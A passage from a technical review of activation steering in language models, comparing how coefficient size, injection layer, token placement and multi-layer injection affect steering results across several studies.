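| Coefficient | "the" | "pleasant" | "joy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

As the coefficient rises, "pleasant" becomes more likely and then less likely, even though the vector favours it throughout. At a coefficient of 6, the model would write almost nothing but "joy".

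Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw the same rise and fall for individual tokens in real language models. But in their theory, the total probability of the steered concept levels off without falling. A falling trait score therefore needs another cause, and degenerate text is a likely one. In some of their experiments, punctuation became the most probable output at high strengths. They also proved that with a very large coefficient, normalisation makes a transformer's output depend only on the steering vector and not on the prompt.

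Some behaviours don't follow an inverted U as strength increases. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), the effect on autonomy and deference grew until the output suddenly collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse at intermediate strengths and changed into a different, stable behaviour at high ones. For the other two traits studied, more steering only suppressed the model's usual behaviour. In VIAS, compliance went up and down with strength even where the text stayed coherent. Testing only one weak and one strong coefficient can therefore miss the best setting.

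Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest coefficient that doesn't make the output degenerate, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit. A fair layer sweep would repeat both steps at every layer. It helps to use the same list of relative strengths η at each layer and convert them to coefficients with α = ηr/‖v‖, so that every search covers the same relative range.

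### Whether the middle-layer peak survives

The best evidence that injection strength distorts comparisons between layers comes from *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They steered seven instruction-tuned models with 2 to 70 billion parameters at different layers, using 20 behavioural patterns such as organisation and financial risk-taking. They made the vectors from written reasons for choosing one option or the other, and added them at both prompt and reply tokens. At each layer, they looked for the pair of negative and positive coefficients that changed the model's choices most, and rejected any range in which 1% or more of the answers were unreadable.

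Without that filter, some early layers seemed easy to steer only because one of the two coefficients had ruined the answers. After filtering, steering peaked at relative depths of 0.26 to 0.28 in the Llama models, 0.41 to 0.51 in Qwen2.5 and 0.44 to 0.49 in Gemma 2. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of choices that steering could change averaged 0.82 to 0.89 around layers 8 to 12 for five of the patterns and fell below 0.30 after layer 14.

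Tuning the coefficient therefore didn't spread the effect evenly over the layers or move it to either end. But Liu and colleagues found earlier peaks than Raj's A/B sweeps did: layer 8 instead of 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 8B, and layer 11 instead of 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5 7B. The late peak in Qwen2.5 7B is therefore not a fixed property of the model. The tuning may not have caused the shift, since the vectors and injection positions also differed. Liu and colleagues also used vectors of length 1 and set the range of coefficients for each model, so their largest coefficient could have been too weak for late layers.

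Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tuned the coefficient at each layer for five of the CAA behaviours in three models. They tested whether they could find good layers with the discriminability index, which needs no steering:

d′ = (distance between the two group averages) / (typical spread within a group)

d′ measures how well activations from matching and opposite answers separate along the steering direction. Doubling the length of every activation at a layer leaves d′ unchanged, so the growth of the residual stream can't affect it. On A/B questions, the layer with the highest d′ gave a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer, and the best of the three layers with the highest d′ gave 97%. This suggests that layers differ in more than the strength of the intervention. A control with randomly chosen layers would make the evidence stronger,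 because these figures would also be high if most layers worked about equally well.

Hundia and colleagues tested only layers 10 to 31, which excludes the layer where Liu and colleagues found the peak in Llama 3.1 8B. Raj's finer search also covered only layers near the first peak. Neither experiment shows whether a tuned coefficient would make the earliest layers competitive for vectors made from answer letters.

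Some differences between layers remain when vectors have equal length. Gao and colleagues rescaled their vectors to one length and repeated their test with reassigned answer letters at four depths from 0.5 to 0.875. At 0.5, the vectors pushed answers more towards the old meaning than the old letter, and at the later depths they pushed more towards the old letter. The vectors' strength relative to the stream could still have varied, because the stream's length did. But a weaker intervention would normally shrink both effects, so differences in strength can't easily explain the reversal.

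Steering can also still work best in late layers after correcting for relative strength. Wu and colleagues arrived at a depth of 0.8 through a search that varied the relative strength at each depth. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives weaker evidence for late layers because it used fixed coefficients. In Gemma 2 2B, later layers generally gave better accuracy on a test of general knowledge, and large coefficients did the most harm in early layers. If the residual stream has a smaller norm in early layers, a fixed coefficient is relatively stronger there, which would produce the same pattern even if the layers were equally good places to steer.

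## Why injections in early and late layers do less

Matching the relative strength at every layer removes only some of the differences between layers. The rest must come from what the model does with the added vector. Researchers have suggested that the model has not yet formed the concept in early layers, that too little computation remains after late layers to act on it, and that layers after the injection undo what steering adds.

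Experiments can test each suggestion. If the concept hasn't formed by an early layer, a vector computed there should steer poorly, but a good vector from elsewhere might still work there. If too little computation remains after a late layer, even the best possible vector should do less there. If later layers undo the change, the change should shrink over those layers, and adding the vector again should help.

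### Whether the concept has formed in early layers

CAA can extract a behaviour only from a layer where the activations differ with that behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues looked for this difference in Llama 2 7B Chat by plotting the activations at the answer letter along the two directions in which they varied most. The activations for A always separated from those for B, because the letters are different tokens. Activations for answers that matched the behaviour separated from those for opposite answers only from about a third of the way through the model, and the change was abrupt. For refusal, the two groups overlapped at layer 9 and were separate at layer 10. A two-dimensional plot can hide a weaker difference, so the behaviour may be present less prominently in earlier layers.

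A vector from layer 5 may therefore capture little of the behaviour. But when Panickssery and colleagues added the layer-13 vector at earlier layers, it still worked, and at some of them it had a larger effect than at layer 13. This suggests that early layers can be steered, but that it is hard to extract a good direction from them.

The vector's greater relative strength in earlier layers may fully explain the larger effect. But for the answers to move in the right direction, the layers after the injection must also be able to use the vector.

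Vectors from different layers also point in different directions. Vectors for the preference for immediate reward were similar in neighbouring layers and less similar in distant ones, though similarity fell more slowly in the second half of the model. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that the representation of an abstract concept changes little between layers once the model has formed it. On this view, a layer-13 vector works in earlier layers because it is close to the form that later layers use.

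Another way to test early layers is to train the vector instead of extracting it, as Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) did in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They started with a vector of zeros at one layer and had the model attempt maths problems. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, then adjusted the vector and left the rest of the model unchanged. They did this one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

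At most layers, the trained vector raised the average score on six maths tests. At many layers it recovered a substantial part of the gain from training the whole model, and the results were similar at many depths. Layers 23 and 24 of the Qwen model did worse than their neighbours, which Sinii and colleagues traced to the normalisation at the start of layer 25. A problem like this is specific to one model and has little to do with the layer's depth.

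These results support the idea that poor vectors are a large part of the problem in early layers. They don't prove it for behaviours such as sycophancy, since the training only rewarded correct maths. The trained vectors could also be any length, so early layers may have needed longer vectors. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, steering Qwen2.5-Omni-7B towards an emotion did almost nothing in layers 0 to 5, but each layer had its own extracted vector, so that result is compatible with either explanation.

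### How much computation remains after late layers

When Panickssery and colleagues moved the layer-13 vector to later layers, its effect dropped steeply around layer 17, just over halfway through the model. They suggest that the model has already used the information about the behaviour by then, so changing it no longer has the same effect.

Two simpler explanations fit the steep drop less well. The first is growth of the residual stream, which weakens a fixed vector only gradually. At GPT-2-XL's rate of 4.5% per layer, the vector would lose only about 16% of its relative strength over four layers. The stream in Llama 2 may grow faster, but it would have to grow suddenly near layer 17 to produce a steep drop. The second is that the layer-13 direction is wrong for later layers. A sudden mismatch is unlikely, though, because vectors from different layers lose their similarity more slowly in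 that half of the model.

An injection's effect depends more on whether the layers that use the information are still to come than on how many layers are left. Rajaram and colleagues' experiment with image tokens fits this account, because changing those tokens had little effect once attention had moved their content elsewhere. The number of layers left can't be the whole problem, because nearly half the model still follows layer 17.

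The last layer is the extreme case, since only the final conversion into logits comes after it. Let u(z) be the row of the final matrix that produces the logit of token z. Ignoring the last normalisation, adding αv changes that logit by

Δlogit(z) = α · (u(z) · v)

A vector added at the last layer shifts each letter's logit by the same amount on every prompt, so it can't consistently favor the matching answer when that answer's letter changes between A/B questions. If each letter is correct half the time, the logit gains and losses cancel, and a sweep over layers should show almost no average effect at the last layer, however good the vector is.

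A last-layer vector can still have a large effect when the same few words help on every prompt. Sinii and colleagues trained one for Qwen2.5-Math-7B that closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the original model and the fully trained one. Its direction was closest to the token "To", and across 1,000 problems it raised that token's probability more than any other's, mainly at the start of the answer.

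Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the gain from the vector. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the last-layer vector mainly promoted "Step" as the first word, and it closed much less of the gap. When the model always picked the most probable token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, probably because the vector kept promoting the same words later in the answer, where they were no longer useful.

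In the Qwen model, Sinii and colleagues found that a vector one layer earlier gave a larger gain than the last-layer vector. When they routed the earlier vector around the last layer, so that it reached only the final conversion, the gain fell to about that of the last-layer vector. When the vector skipped only that layer's attention, more than half of the gain remained, so the layer's feed-forward network produced much of the extra gain.

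The vector favoured "To", and through that network it also promoted words such as "calculations" over "solution", along with line breaks and code-comment symbols, which often come before mathematical working. This is direct evidence that computation after an injection adds to its effect, and that even one layer can make a difference.

Steering also loses its effect near the output in free writing. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, emotion vectors did almost nothing in the last three layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, even though they had the same relative strength at every layer. The paper explains this with the logit lens, which applies the final matrix to the stream at an earlier layer to see which tokens the model would predict there. In emotional prompts, the word for the emotion typically ranked around ten-thousandth until layer 22, then jumped to first or second at layer 23. The model seems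 to select a word at that layer, which would leave less for later injections to change.

The timing fits, but the evidence for it comes from one model. The maths experiment shows that a last-layer vector can still change which word comes next. The vector can't adapt its effect to the prompt, but steering towards a word such as "Paris" hardly requires that.

### Whether later layers undo the change

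*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar the outputs of different layers are on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, the outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and in some cases it was as low as −0.4. If layers only built on one another, this similarity should be near zero or positive, so the negative values indicate that each layer was partly reversing the one before it. Layers further apart did not show this opposition.

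The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model. It appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. It developed gradually during pretraining, before any instruction tuning.

To check that one layer was responding to the other, Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's output up or down before the next layer read it. As the output grew, the next layer opposed it more strongly, in a nearly linear relationship. They then approximated the next layer by a linear function and looked at how it treats small changes in different directions. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, a change Δ leaves the layer as

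Δ' = (1 + λ)Δ

The next layer removes a change when the eigenvalue λ is −1, leaves it as it is when λ is 0, and increases it by half when λ is 0.5. For the directions that made up most of the previous layer's output, the eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the next layer removed some parts of that output and strengthened others.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering may need large coefficients because it must overcome this correction, which starts to weaken when the previous layer's output is more than doubled. They also suggest steering along directions that the next layer preserves. Both ideas are conjectures because the researchers scaled the model's own outputs and didn't add steering vectors. A sycophancy vector, for example, might lie mostly in directions that the next layer preserves.

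Even if this correction does act on steering vectors, it can't explain the whole pattern across layers. It is strongest in the first two-thirds of the model, so it would make late layers the easiest to steer, the opposite of what A/B sweeps show. It would also affect the middle layers, where those sweeps peak. Phi-4-Multimodal, one of the three models in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, steered best at layer 15 of 32, close to the middle. If it lacks the correction, as the other Phi models do, a middle peak can arise without it.

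The change a steering vector makes can also shift direction in later layers without being undone. Sinii and colleagues compared the residual stream with and without their trained vectors at every layer after the injection. In the Qwen model, one layer after the injection, the change pointed in nearly the same direction at every token, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the mean change. The directions then varied more between tokens in later layers, but the similarity stayed above 0.3 and rose again near the output.

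By the time the change from an early vector reached a later layer, it was almost at right angles to the vector trained for that layer, so an early vector doesn't work by turning into the later one. Yet most vectors had similar effects at the end of the model. The average changes there from any two injection layers other than the last had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, while their similarity to the change from the last-layer vector was only about 0.21. The effect of early vectors therefore lasted to the end of the model, though it may have shrunk, because cosine similarity measures direction and not length.

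In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the effect of steering at a single early layer faded before the output. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct read short stories and rate how happy, sad or angry the story was after every sentence. They then trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the activations and used each probe's weights as a steering vector. When they added the happiness vector at layer 8 alone, the probes detected the intended change there, but it disappeared within a few layers. When they steered at layers 7 to 14, the change lasted to the output.

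Bigelow and colleagues conclude that later layers repaired the single change. This is different from a model correcting steered text as it writes. But difference-in-means vectors, as in CAA, worked at a single layer of the same model, so the vector was at least part of the problem. A probe only has to predict the rating, and it may give weight to a coordinate just because that helps cancel noise in another one. There is no reason to expect later layers to use such a direction in the same way.

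### Steering at several layers at once

Multi-layer steering adds a vector at each of several layers, usually a different vector for each layer. The later vectors are added to a residual stream that the earlier ones have already changed. If the model removes part of each change, later injections replace what was removed. But injections also add up when the model removes nothing, so a larger effect from steering several layers doesn't prove that the model was counteracting the steering.

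The table shows the difference with a simplified calculation of the size of the change just after the eighth consecutive layer. The calculation assumes that a fixed fraction of any change survives each layer, that all the vectors point in the same direction, and that each injection is 1 unit long.

| Fraction surviving each layer | One injection, at the first layer | Injections at all eight layers | Length one injection would need to match |
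|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 3.1 | 38 |

Eight injections have a larger effect than one in both cases. The cases differ only in how large a single injection must be to match the effect of all eight. A fair test of correction must therefore include single injections with larger coefficients.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* describes a 26-fold gap between good and bad layers, but that figure compares injections at four layers with an injection at one. Adding joy vectors at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B raised the measured probability of joy in the output by 0.55, compared with 0.02 for layer 27 alone. Layer 18 alone raised it by 0.15, about 7 times as much as layer 27.

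The same paper tested 12 pairs of layers. Steering both layers had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects in 8 pairs for joy and 7 for anger. For sadness, half the pairs did worse than the best single layer. The larger effects are consistent with a second injection restoring what the model removed, but they would also appear if weak steering does little and the effect grows faster and faster as the strength rises.

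Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) make a better comparison in *CircuitSteer*, where they argue that repeated injections stop the stream from returning to its unsteered path. They tried CAA at one layer and at several, with a range of coefficients, and kept only operating points within a limit on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. The tasks were to reduce anger, sycophancy and, on two datasets, toxicity in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

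In five of the eight combinations of task and model, both single-layer and multi-layer CAA had an acceptable operating point. Steering at several layers reduced the behaviour more in four of the five. On one of the toxicity datasets, for example, it gave a reduction of 0.070 in Gemma, compared with 0.022 for a single layer. The exception was anger in Gemma, where the reduction was 0.041 with several layers and 0.046 with one. These results suggest that repeated injections can achieve reductions that a single larger one can't, but the differences are small and each test used only 50 prompts of the target kind. Neither version had an acceptable operating point for sycophancy in either model.

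Steering more layers can also weaken the effect. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, steered five instruction-tuned models on six sets of persona questions with a coefficient of 1 at each chosen layer. In a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, the average probability of the target answer was 67% without steering. Steering layers chosen by LayerNavigator raised it to 74% with one layer and 81% with two, but only 75% with three. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probability stayed between 85% and 86% whether they steered one, two or three layers.

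One possible cause is that the later vectors come from the unsteered model and no longer suit the stream once earlier injections have changed it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by recomputing the vectors and choosing the next layer again after each injection. With their main layer-selection method, this lowered the score in 8 of 10 comparisons, usually by less than a point, so outdated vectors don't seem to be the main problem.

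Differences in direction between the vectors injected at different layers may matter more. Saadatinia and colleagues built multi-layer vectors from sparse autoencoder features, which they required to point in similar directions in successive layers. When they dropped or reversed this requirement, fluency collapsed on the hardest behaviours.

Training the vectors together is another way to make them compatible. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors at all layers at once, and these outperformed every single-layer vector when the model sampled its tokens at random, but several single-layer vectors matched them when the model always picked the most probable token. Part of the advantage of steering at all layers therefore came from making the model's choices less random.

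### Whether a readable layer is also a steerable one

If early layers lack the concept, one option is to steer at the layer where a probe detects it best. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* tested this in three models that handle text, sound and images. The probes learned to recognise five emotions, and a separate classifier scored the emotion in the steered text.

| Model | Layers | Best layer for the probe (depth) | Best layer for steering (depth) | Correlation across layers |
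|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (0.96) | 20 (0.71) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.78) | 15 (0.47) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.28) | 19 (0.53) | 0.36 |

The researchers defined a mismatch in advance as peaks for reading and steering at least five layers apart, or a correlation between the two below 0.30. All three models met the first criterion and none met the second. Layers that were easier to read tended to be easier to steer, but the tendency was too weak for choosing the best layer to steer.

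The distance between the peaks also exaggerates the mismatch in the Qwen model, because its probe had already reached 95% of its best accuracy at layer 20, where steering worked best. Layer 27 is better evidence that a layer can be easy to read but almost useless for steering. The probe was most accurate there, but adding the joy vector had no more effect than adding a random one.

The MiniCPM result is less reliable. Steering that model towards joy at four layers at once had no detectable effect, so the position of its best single layer may be mostly noise.

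The paper proposes a formula that combines readability with the number of layers left:

effect at layer ℓ ∝ max(0, p(ℓ) − θ) · max(0, L − ℓ − τ)

Here p(ℓ) is the probe's accuracy, L is the last layer, θ is the minimum accuracy that steering needs and τ is the minimum number of remaining layers. The formula predicted the best layer exactly in Qwen2.5-Omni, missed it by one layer in Phi-4-Multimodal and missed it by nine in MiniCPM. Even the two close predictions are weak evidence for the formula, because the researchers fitted both thresholds separately to each model to predict a single number.

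*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 between readability and steering success, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. But Billa measured readability with the logit lens rather than a trained probe. A layer's score is the share of prompts for which the unembedding matrix, applied to the residual stream at that layer, already gives the correct next token, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of".

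The correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 also compare concepts, not layers. For each of 24 concepts, Billa paired the highest readability score at any layer with the largest steering effect at any layer. The result helps predict which concepts can be steered. Some of the correlation comes from concepts with almost no readability and almost no steering effect. Without them, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two smaller models but stayed above 0.8 in three others.

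Across layers, the correlations between readability and steering success ranged from 0.63 to 0.92, partly because both increase with depth. After Billa controlled for depth, the correlation in Gemma 2 2B was 0.51. For four of five types of question in that model, steering at the layer with the highest score worked as well as, or almost as well as, steering at the best layer. For geography, the highest-scoring layer was layer 25, where steering had only 0.1% of the effect it had at layer 22.

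Billa's results for trained probes agree with *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*. In Gemma 2 2B, a trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering in early layers had no effect. A probe can use any difference between the activations, including one that later layers ignore. The logit lens only detects information that is already in the form the final matrix uses, so it is a stricter test.

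That strictness helps when the goal is to produce a particular word. When Billa steered Gemma 2 2B from London towards Paris at layer 22 of 26, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at layer 13 had no effect. But the lens can indicate a layer that is too late when the goal is a broader change in the text. In Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion words first appeared in the lens at layer 23, three layers after the best layer for steering. In a separate test, Billa successfully steered refusal at the middle layer of a small Llama model.

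Other scores for choosing layers are computed from the examples used to make the vector, without steering the model. Nguyen and colleagues found that choosing a single layer by how well the two groups of activations separate did worse than choosing at random in three of five models. Their own score, which measures how widely the differences between paired examples spread, did better than random choice in all five.

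### Whether steering has to recreate the model's natural activations

The idea that a concept must form before it can be steered assumes that steering puts the model into a state it would normally reach on its own. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this assumption with two simple language tasks. A Qwen model turned present-tense verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model translated English words into Spanish.

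Each prompt contained ten worked examples and a new word. Correct prompts gave the right answer for every example, while shuffled prompts put the same answers next to the wrong words, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. To make the steering vector, Shih and colleagues averaged the outputs of selected attention heads on 45 correct prompts. They added it at the last token of a shuffled prompt, at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama.

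They compared this with patching, which replaced the activation at the shuffled prompt's last token with the one from the matching correct prompt, either at the chosen layer only or at that layer and every later one. Patching the later layers too produced the correct answer on all 64 test prompts, so they defined its average effect on the answer's log-probability as 1.

| Change at the last token of the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
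|---|---|---|
| Natural activation, chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Natural activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector at its normal strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

The natural activation at the chosen layer had almost no effect, and a steering vector as long as the natural difference between the two prompts had almost none either. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so they must have changed the answer in some way other than recreating the model's usual state at that point.

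The natural activation at layer 7 or 8 contained too little about the task to change the answer, but a vector added there still changed it. This weakens the link between where a concept forms and where steering can work. The vector had to be far larger than any natural difference at that layer, which may be a drawback of steering before the model has formed the concept.

The vector's size alone wasn't always enough to produce the intended effect. In Llama, four other vectors of the same length had little effect or pushed the answer the wrong way. In Qwen, three related vectors worked slightly better than the intended one, and only a random vector was clearly weaker. Success in Qwen is therefore weak evidence that the intended vector's direction represents the task.

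Shih and colleagues also added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, using four language tasks in the two models. Subtracting it soon afterwards removed the task-specific effect, and much of the effect survived only when they subtracted it late in the model. So the early layers had not turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task, and the effect still depended on the vector staying in the residual stream. Many later layers could therefore weaken an early injection, though this experiment doesn't show that they do.

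These findings come from one selected task and layer in each model, and they may not apply to CAA. CAA changed behaviour with vectors about as long as the natural difference. It also adds them at every token after the prompt, while Shih and colleagues changed only one.

A small change at one layer can work when the model stores the relevant information there. Shih and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to track a changing state and write it down after each move. They altered the internal value of one written state at layer 12 without changing the visible text. In two versions of the task, the model calculated the next state from the altered value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random changes of the same kind.

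## Which token the vector is read from and which tokens it is added to

The choice of tokens the vector is added to affects how it reaches the output, how large the coefficient must be and how much the steering harms other abilities. The choice of token it is read from can matter just as much. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards about 100 fears, such as a fear of marriage. Vectors read from one token worked for 74.5% of the fears, while vectors read from the next token worked for 9.3%.

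### How a steered token affects later ones

Attention in each layer consists of several parallel units called heads. A head computes three vectors from the stream at each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and the better a key matches, the more of that token's value the head copies. If q is the current query, and k_j and v_j are the key and value at token j, the head's output is

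o = Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j, where a_j = exp(q · k_j / √n)

Here n is the number of coordinates in q, and a_j is the raw attention weight of token j.

Suppose a program adds a vector r to the stream at token j. If we ignore normalisation, this changes the token's value in the next layer by W_V r and multiplies its raw attention weight by exp(q · W_K r / √n), where W_K and W_V are the matrices that turn the stream into keys and values. The vector therefore changes both what later tokens receive from token j and how much of it they receive.

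A vector added to a prompt token can affect every later token, even if the program never adds it again. Later tokens can't alter earlier ones, so a token's keys and values stay the same once the model has computed them. Programs store them in a key–value cache instead of reprocessing the whole text for every new token. Adding the vector changes the keys and values stored for the prompt token, and every later token can attend to them.

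A vector added to a generated token also changes the cache, and it directly affects the next prediction because the model predicts each new token from the residual stream at the newest token. The same is true of the last prompt token, from which the model predicts the first token of the reply.

The effect of steering can also persist through the generated text. If steering makes a reply begin with "Sorry", that word becomes part of the input for later tokens, and a refusal becomes likely without further steering.

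A vector added only to generated tokens can't affect the first token of the reply, because the model predicts that token from the unsteered prompt. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, added vectors this way to steer models towards occupations such as corporate lawyer. On an A/B question where the reply starts with the answer letter, this placement wouldn't change the answer.

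### How the layer limits which tokens matter

A vector added after a given layer changes keys and values only in later layers. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, a vector added to a prompt token after layer 13 changes that token's keys and values in the remaining 19 layers. A vector added after layer 31 changes them only in layer 32, and a vector added after layer 32 doesn't change them at all.

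After the final layer, adding a vector to any prompt token except the last has no effect on the output, however large the vector is. The model predicts the next token from the last position alone, and no attention layers remain to carry information there from other positions. The cache doesn't change either, so later predictions are also unaffected. Adding the vector to the last prompt token shifts the logits for the first token of the reply, but it can affect the rest of the reply only by changing which token the model picks first.

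The results of a layer sweep can thus depend on which tokens the experimenter steers. The effect of steering only the early part of the prompt must fall to zero by the final layer. Steering every generated token can still have an effect there, which is why a last-layer vector could improve maths answers in Sinii and colleagues' experiment. In practice, steering prompt tokens can lose its effect long before the final layer, as it did for the image tokens in Rajaram and colleagues' test.

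### The placements in use

Turner and colleagues added their vector at the start of the prompt. Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested steering at the last prompt token alone in *One Token Can Be Enough*. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steered every prompt token in the main experiments of *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. (This is a different group from the Gao and colleagues who reassigned the answer letters.) Davarmanesh and colleagues steered every token in both the prompt and the reply.

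| Tokens that receive the vector | Example | Effect on the reply's first token | Effect on later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt tokens | Turner and colleagues | Through attention | Through attention |
| Last prompt token | Zhu and Zhu | Direct | Through attention |
| All prompt tokens | Gao, Zhang and colleagues | Direct and through attention | Through attention |
| Generated tokens | Sampedro Mazon and colleagues | None | Direct and through attention |
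| All tokens | Davarmanesh and colleagues | Direct and through attention | Direct and through attention |

In every row, the words that steering has already changed can also affect the rest of the reply. Other experiments steer a random or automatically selected subset of tokens.

### How the placement changes the coefficient

A coefficient that works for one placement can be far too weak or too strong for another. Gao, Zhang and colleagues steered two instruction-tuned models with mean-difference vectors and set a separate maximum coefficient for each placement.

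| Tokens that receive the vector | Maximum in Gemma (2 billion parameters) | Maximum in Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

These figures are the upper limits of the ranges the researchers chose to search, not measured optima. The researchers set each limit at roughly the point where most outputs began to break down, so the figures reflect how much steering the models tolerated. They don't show which placement had the strongest effect before that point.

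Surprisingly, the models tolerated as large a coefficient at every generated token as at a single prompt token. This may be partly because the replies were at most 32 tokens long, which left little time for damage to build up. The maximum coefficient for steering every token was only 3, close to the 5 for steering the prompt alone, so most of the sensitivity in these tests seems to come from the prompt tokens.

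In an experiment with longer answers, adding the vector at every generation step required a much smaller coefficient than adding it once, while the model processed the prompt. Zhang and Viteri (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*, wanted to make models reason step by step without a prompt telling them to. To build the vector, they averaged the activations on about 300 questions under an instruction to think step by step and subtracted the average under an instruction to answer immediately.

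| Model | Injection | Layer | Coefficient | Average score on four reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Single | 16 | 20 | 71.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Continuous | 13 | 1 | 71.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Single | 15 | 10 | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Continuous | 10 | 0.5 | 51.4% |

In both models, the coefficient for a single injection was 20 times as large. This ratio doesn't isolate the effect of placement, because the layer also changed, and with it the vector and the length of the stream. The averages also hide differences between tests. With a single injection, Mistral scored 3.9 points higher on a set of science questions but 4.1 points lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Zhang and Viteri compared the steered models with a step-by-step prompt, which scored 69.8% in Llama and 50.1% in Mistral. They reported no scores for the models with neither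 steering nor that prompt, so it is unclear how much either injection contributed.

Zhu and Zhu derive a rule for replacing a weak injection at many tokens with a strong one at a single token. Suppose a program adds λr at each token in a set S. To have about the same effect on a head's output by steering only token j, the coefficient should be

β = λ · (Σ a_i over the tokens i in S) / a_j

If a later token attends equally to 20 steered tokens, matching their combined effect by steering only one of them takes a coefficient 20 times as large. The coefficient is divided by the chosen token's share of that attention, so a token that receives half of it needs a coefficient only twice as large. This rule works best when the vector barely changes the attention weights. In OLMo 3 7B, when a single injection replaced 128 weaker ones, the predicted coefficient gave the smallest average error of those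 tested.

The rule helps explain why the coefficient can be much larger when steering only the last prompt token than when steering the whole prompt. But it accounts only for attention to steered tokens, not for the direct effect of steering on each new prediction, so it can't predict the full difference between single and continuous injection.

### When shifting one token can match a prompt

A prompt adds tokens that later tokens can attend to, while steering changes the activations of existing tokens. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain assumptions, shifting the activation of one existing token can have exactly the same effect on an attention head as adding a prompt token.

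Let t be the last token of the user's text and p an instruction token added after it. Together they contribute a_t v_t + a_p v_p to the top of the fraction for the head's output, and a_t + a_p to the bottom. A steered version of t can replace both tokens if its new weight and value are

a′_t = a_t + a_p

v′_t = (a_t v_t + a_p v_p) / (a_t + a_p)

For example, suppose values are single numbers. Token t has a weight of 3 and a value of 2, the instruction token p has a weight of 1 and a value of 6, and all other tokens together have a weight of 4 and a value of 0. With p, the head's output is (3 × 2 + 1 × 6) / 8 = 1.5. Without p, the output is 6 / 7, or about 0.86. If p is still absent, raising the weight of t to 4 and its value to 3 brings the output back to 4 × 3 / 8 = 1.5.

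The same vector r has to produce both changes. The required value fixes W_V r, but adding any direction that W_V maps to zero to r leaves the value unchanged. The theorem assumes that at least one of these directions changes how well the key matches the current query, so adding the right amount of it sets the attention weight without changing the value.

The proof covers one head in one layer, keeps the query and the other tokens fixed, and leaves out normalisation and information about token positions. The vector depends on the prompt, text and query, so it isn't a reusable steering vector. For a different query, the match stays exact only if the change in the query is at right angles to two particular directions (or one, if they coincide). Otherwise, the error is at most proportional to the new query's distance from the nearest query that matches exactly. Each extra prompt token or steered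 token can add another direction to which the change must be at right angles, so fewer changes keep the match exact. With several heads, there may be no single vector that matches them all.

Zhu and Zhu tested these predictions on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, with normalisation and position information included. They fitted a vector to match a prompt's effect for one query, then altered the query. The error was very small when the altered query stayed within the predicted set and grew as the query moved away from that set. Longer prompts and more steered tokens generally made the match worse.

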